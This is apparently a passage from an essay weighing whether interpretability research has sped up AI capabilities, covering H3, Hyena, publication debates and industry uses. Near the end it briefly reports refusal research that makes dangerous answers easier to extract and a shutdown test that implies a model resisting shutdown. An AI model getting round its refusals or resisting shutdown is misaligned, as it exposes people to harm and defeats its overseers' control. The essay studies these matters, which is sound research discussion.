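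Interpretability research did still have an influence. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) mentions two then-recent capabilities papers, apparently these, that cited Anthropic's induction heads research as a core motivation. Hobbhahn and Chan confirmed this with the researchers.

Training programs had little to do with either design. None of the alumni traced in earlier sections was an author, and the main interpretability findings came from Anthropic in 2021 and 2022, when MATS had barely started. REMIX participants were learning about induction heads the same month the H3 paper appeared.

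Neel Nanda is more closely connected, because he coauthored one of the Anthropic papers. Poli and colleagues also thanked him and others for their inspiring research, citing a 2023 paper that was probably his study of grokking. Grokking is when a network suddenly learns a general rule long after memorizing its examples. That spring, Nanda wrote that he would be pretty surprised if his grokking work were directly useful for capabilities. The acknowledgement doesn't prove him wrong, because his work could have inspired Poli and colleagues without giving them anything they used.

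It is harder to tell whether the two designs affected the most capable models. The largest H3 hybrid had 2.7 billion parameters and Hyena's language models had under a billion, far fewer than the leading models of the time. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023), a LessWrong post about the two papers, predicted that this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art. Its author still took the risks of publishing more seriously after learning about the papers.

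In the comments, Lawrence Chan wrote that researchers had credited interpretability for capability advances before, but as far as he knew, none of those advances had contributed to state-of-the-art models. He thought almost all attempts to build extra structure into networks stop helping as the networks grow. A few changes have lasted, including attention and residual connections, which let information skip past a layer, but Chan didn't suggest these came from interpretability.

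Some developers have since released large models that combine attention with layers that need less computation, so the general approach has done better than the post's author expected. This doesn't show that H3 or Hyena led to those models, because other researchers had built such hybrids before H3. Frontier labs also keep most details of their architectures secret. There is therefore good evidence of this first route for two academic papers, but only weak evidence for anything a frontier lab has sold.

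### Should researchers publish?

H3 worried some people in AI safety when it appeared, and Chan recalled that their concern led to his article with Marius Hobbhahn, who had been a MATS fellow that winter. Chan and Hobbhahn thought publishing was usually right, because alignment probably needs many people who can build on each other's results, and newcomers need public work to get noticed. But a better understanding of networks also helps anyone who wants to improve them, and nobody can take back a finding once it is online.

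Hobbhahn and Chan suggested deciding case by case how widely to share findings. Researchers would first show a finding that could greatly improve capabilities to a few trusted people, and would publish most other work widely. They considered probes fairly safe, and expected very little risk from another circuit that confirms what people already know. They were more concerned about basic discoveries, such as a full explanation of how superposition packs extra concepts into a network, which might also show how to run transformers with a tenth of the computation.

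They also warned that a few decisions about what to publish will matter far more than the rest, so someone who has published five minor findings without causing harm has learned almost nothing about whether to publish a major one.

Respondents disagreed mainly about whether researchers can learn enough to make AI safe without also learning how to make it much more powerful. Lucius Bushnaq, who later worked at Apollo, doubted it. He thought interpretability had done little for capabilities only because it was still so bad. He also thought that alignment probably requires understanding language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2 by hand, and that anyone who could do that might also discover massive improvements.

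Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wanted a large interpretability community whose members would share research with each other but not with outsiders. They would also promise not to use the research to advance capabilities until people understood intelligence well enough to do so wisely. He didn't think the field was close to dangerous insights yet, but he expected it to reach some before it had solved alignment.

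Nanda opposed secrecy because he wanted a large field that included academics, some of whom would be excited about capabilities. He thought choosing good projects mattered more, since research that would be harmful to publish is mostly not worth doing. Stephen Casper, another interpretability researcher, pointed out that many methods for making networks easier to understand also make them perform worse. He thought people should worry at least as much about training on human feedback, a technique from alignment research that was already changing the world.

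One commenter argued that publishing helps safety more than capabilities, because far fewer people work on interpretability and each new finding therefore adds proportionally more to that field. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that capabilities researchers will get more use out of whatever anyone publishes because there are more of them and their problem is easier. This commenter also thought that far more papers had used interpretability to improve capabilities than to improve alignment.

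A reply pointed out a weakness in the second argument. Another idea may add nothing when a problem is easy and people already have several ways to solve it, but a hard problem may have no known solution, so one workable idea could be extremely valuable. Chan believed that few of the capabilities papers led to lasting improvements, which would make the count of papers less alarming.

The programs have mostly sided with Nanda in this debate and encourage fellows to publish, which is sensible for most of their work. Nanda told newcomers to stop worrying about accidental capability advances, because an unsupervised first project is unlikely to produce good research of any kind. His advice applies less to alumni who have spent several years in the field and are starting to make discoveries that others build on.

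### The rocket analogy

*A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* made a stronger claim in October 2024, that interpretability had grown partly because it helps make AI more capable. It compared the field to the space race, which took 4.4% of the American federal budget at its peak. It explained that spending by noting that landing a rocket at a chosen spot on the moon takes much the same technology as landing one in a Soviet city. Similarly, it argued, a company that can see inside its models can find where they are inefficient and better judge whether a change has improved them. It cited Hyena as an example.

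The Apollo analogy doesn't fit the history very well. One commenter noted that NASA spent less than half of the Apollo budget on launch vehicles and tended to modify existing military rockets. Even a perfect analogy couldn't show why AI companies fund interpretability.

The main reply, apparently by the interpretability researcher Leo Gao, was that nobody had yet used interpretability to make "any major counterfactual contribution to capabilities", meaning an advance that wouldn't have happened without it. He didn't treat a paper that introduces a technique as good evidence that the technique works. He hadn't looked closely at Hyena, but assumed that replacements for attention that use less compute were probably bad until someone proved otherwise.

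The post's author asked Gao how sure he was that he would know if interpretability had made models more capable. The question is fair because a lab that had found a better way to train models would have good reason to keep quiet about it. The author also mentioned Anthropic's work on steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity. Gao answered that steering with sparse autoencoders didn't clearly work better than other ways of steering. He expected interpretability to start helping capabilities as it improved, but didn't know whether it would help more than working on capabilities directly.

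The author later said the claim was that interpretability has "strong potential" to boost capabilities. That is easier to defend than saying this potential explains the field's growth, and Gao would probably agree with some of it.

### Influence that nobody can trace

Another commenter was willing to bet against Gao, arguing that Chris Olah, who helped found the field and works at Anthropic, had shaped how a huge number of people think about neural networks. The commenter compared Olah's influence to that of a popular linear algebra textbook. Many of the best researchers learned from the book and are probably better at their jobs as a result, even though nobody can name an AI system that exists because of it.

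Gao wasn't convinced that engineers' most important intuitions came from interpretability. He asked for an example of a paper that had strongly influenced how people think about capabilities, and the reply didn't offer one. He also noted that this kind of influence would count against the rocket analogy, because if a paper's benefits spread across the whole industry, no single company has much commercial reason to pay for it, and companies would fund too little of this work. The other commenter answered that successful companies often make investments that take years to pay off.

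In 2023, two commenters on Hobbhahn and Chan's article had already tried to turn this disagreement into a bet. One, who defended Olah's influence, said that university courses often assign his work, and suggested asking leading machine learning researchers what others should read to become better engineers. The other was willing to bet at even odds that none of Olah's interpretability articles would be among the ten most recommended, and expected advice on debugging and software libraries instead. The first commenter refused even odds and wanted two to one.

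So even the defender put the chance of a place in the top ten below half. A survey like this would be cheap, but it would only show what engineers consider useful, and people often forget where their ideas came from. Untraceable influence is plausible, since so many students read this work, but the evidence for it is much weaker than for H3 and Hyena, where the researchers named their sources.

### Interpretability in training and products

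In 2023, Nanda was particularly interested in using interpretability to improve training on human feedback. He thought this could easily help both capabilities and alignment, but wanted people to try it anyway.

According to a LessWrong commenter, researchers trained a small add-on to a language model together with a probe that detects hallucinations, or false claims the model makes up. The model became more cautious about what it claimed, without any other training to do so. A company could sell that as a better product, and a safety researcher could reasonably call it progress on honesty. The commenter didn't compare this method with training a model directly to be cautious, so it isn't clear that the probe was needed.

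Companies could also use interpretability to choose training data. A commenter on the rocket analogy suggested looking inside a model to find which data would most improve its score on a particular benchmark. But the commenter thought this would be expensive and that researchers can usually guess which data will help.

Program alumni did some of the work closest to practical use, and there is little sign that it made AI much more capable. The sparse autoencoders that Josh Engels helped test didn't consistently beat simpler methods. Andy Arditi's work on refusal makes dangerous answers easier to get, but the models could already produce them. Arthur Conmy's probes check how people use Gemini and don't improve its answers, though they may let Google offer a model it would otherwise have to restrict.

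Simple methods have also worked well for debugging. In the shutdown test, Nanda's colleague only had to read the model's reasoning and reword its instructions. An engineer trying to fix a product would probably start the same way.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that recent breakthroughs had convinced him interpretability was on the right track, but that AI as a whole was further ahead and advancing very quickly. He was arguing for more interpretability research, so he had a reason to emphasize the gap. But if he was right, companies had built their most capable models without understanding much about how they work.
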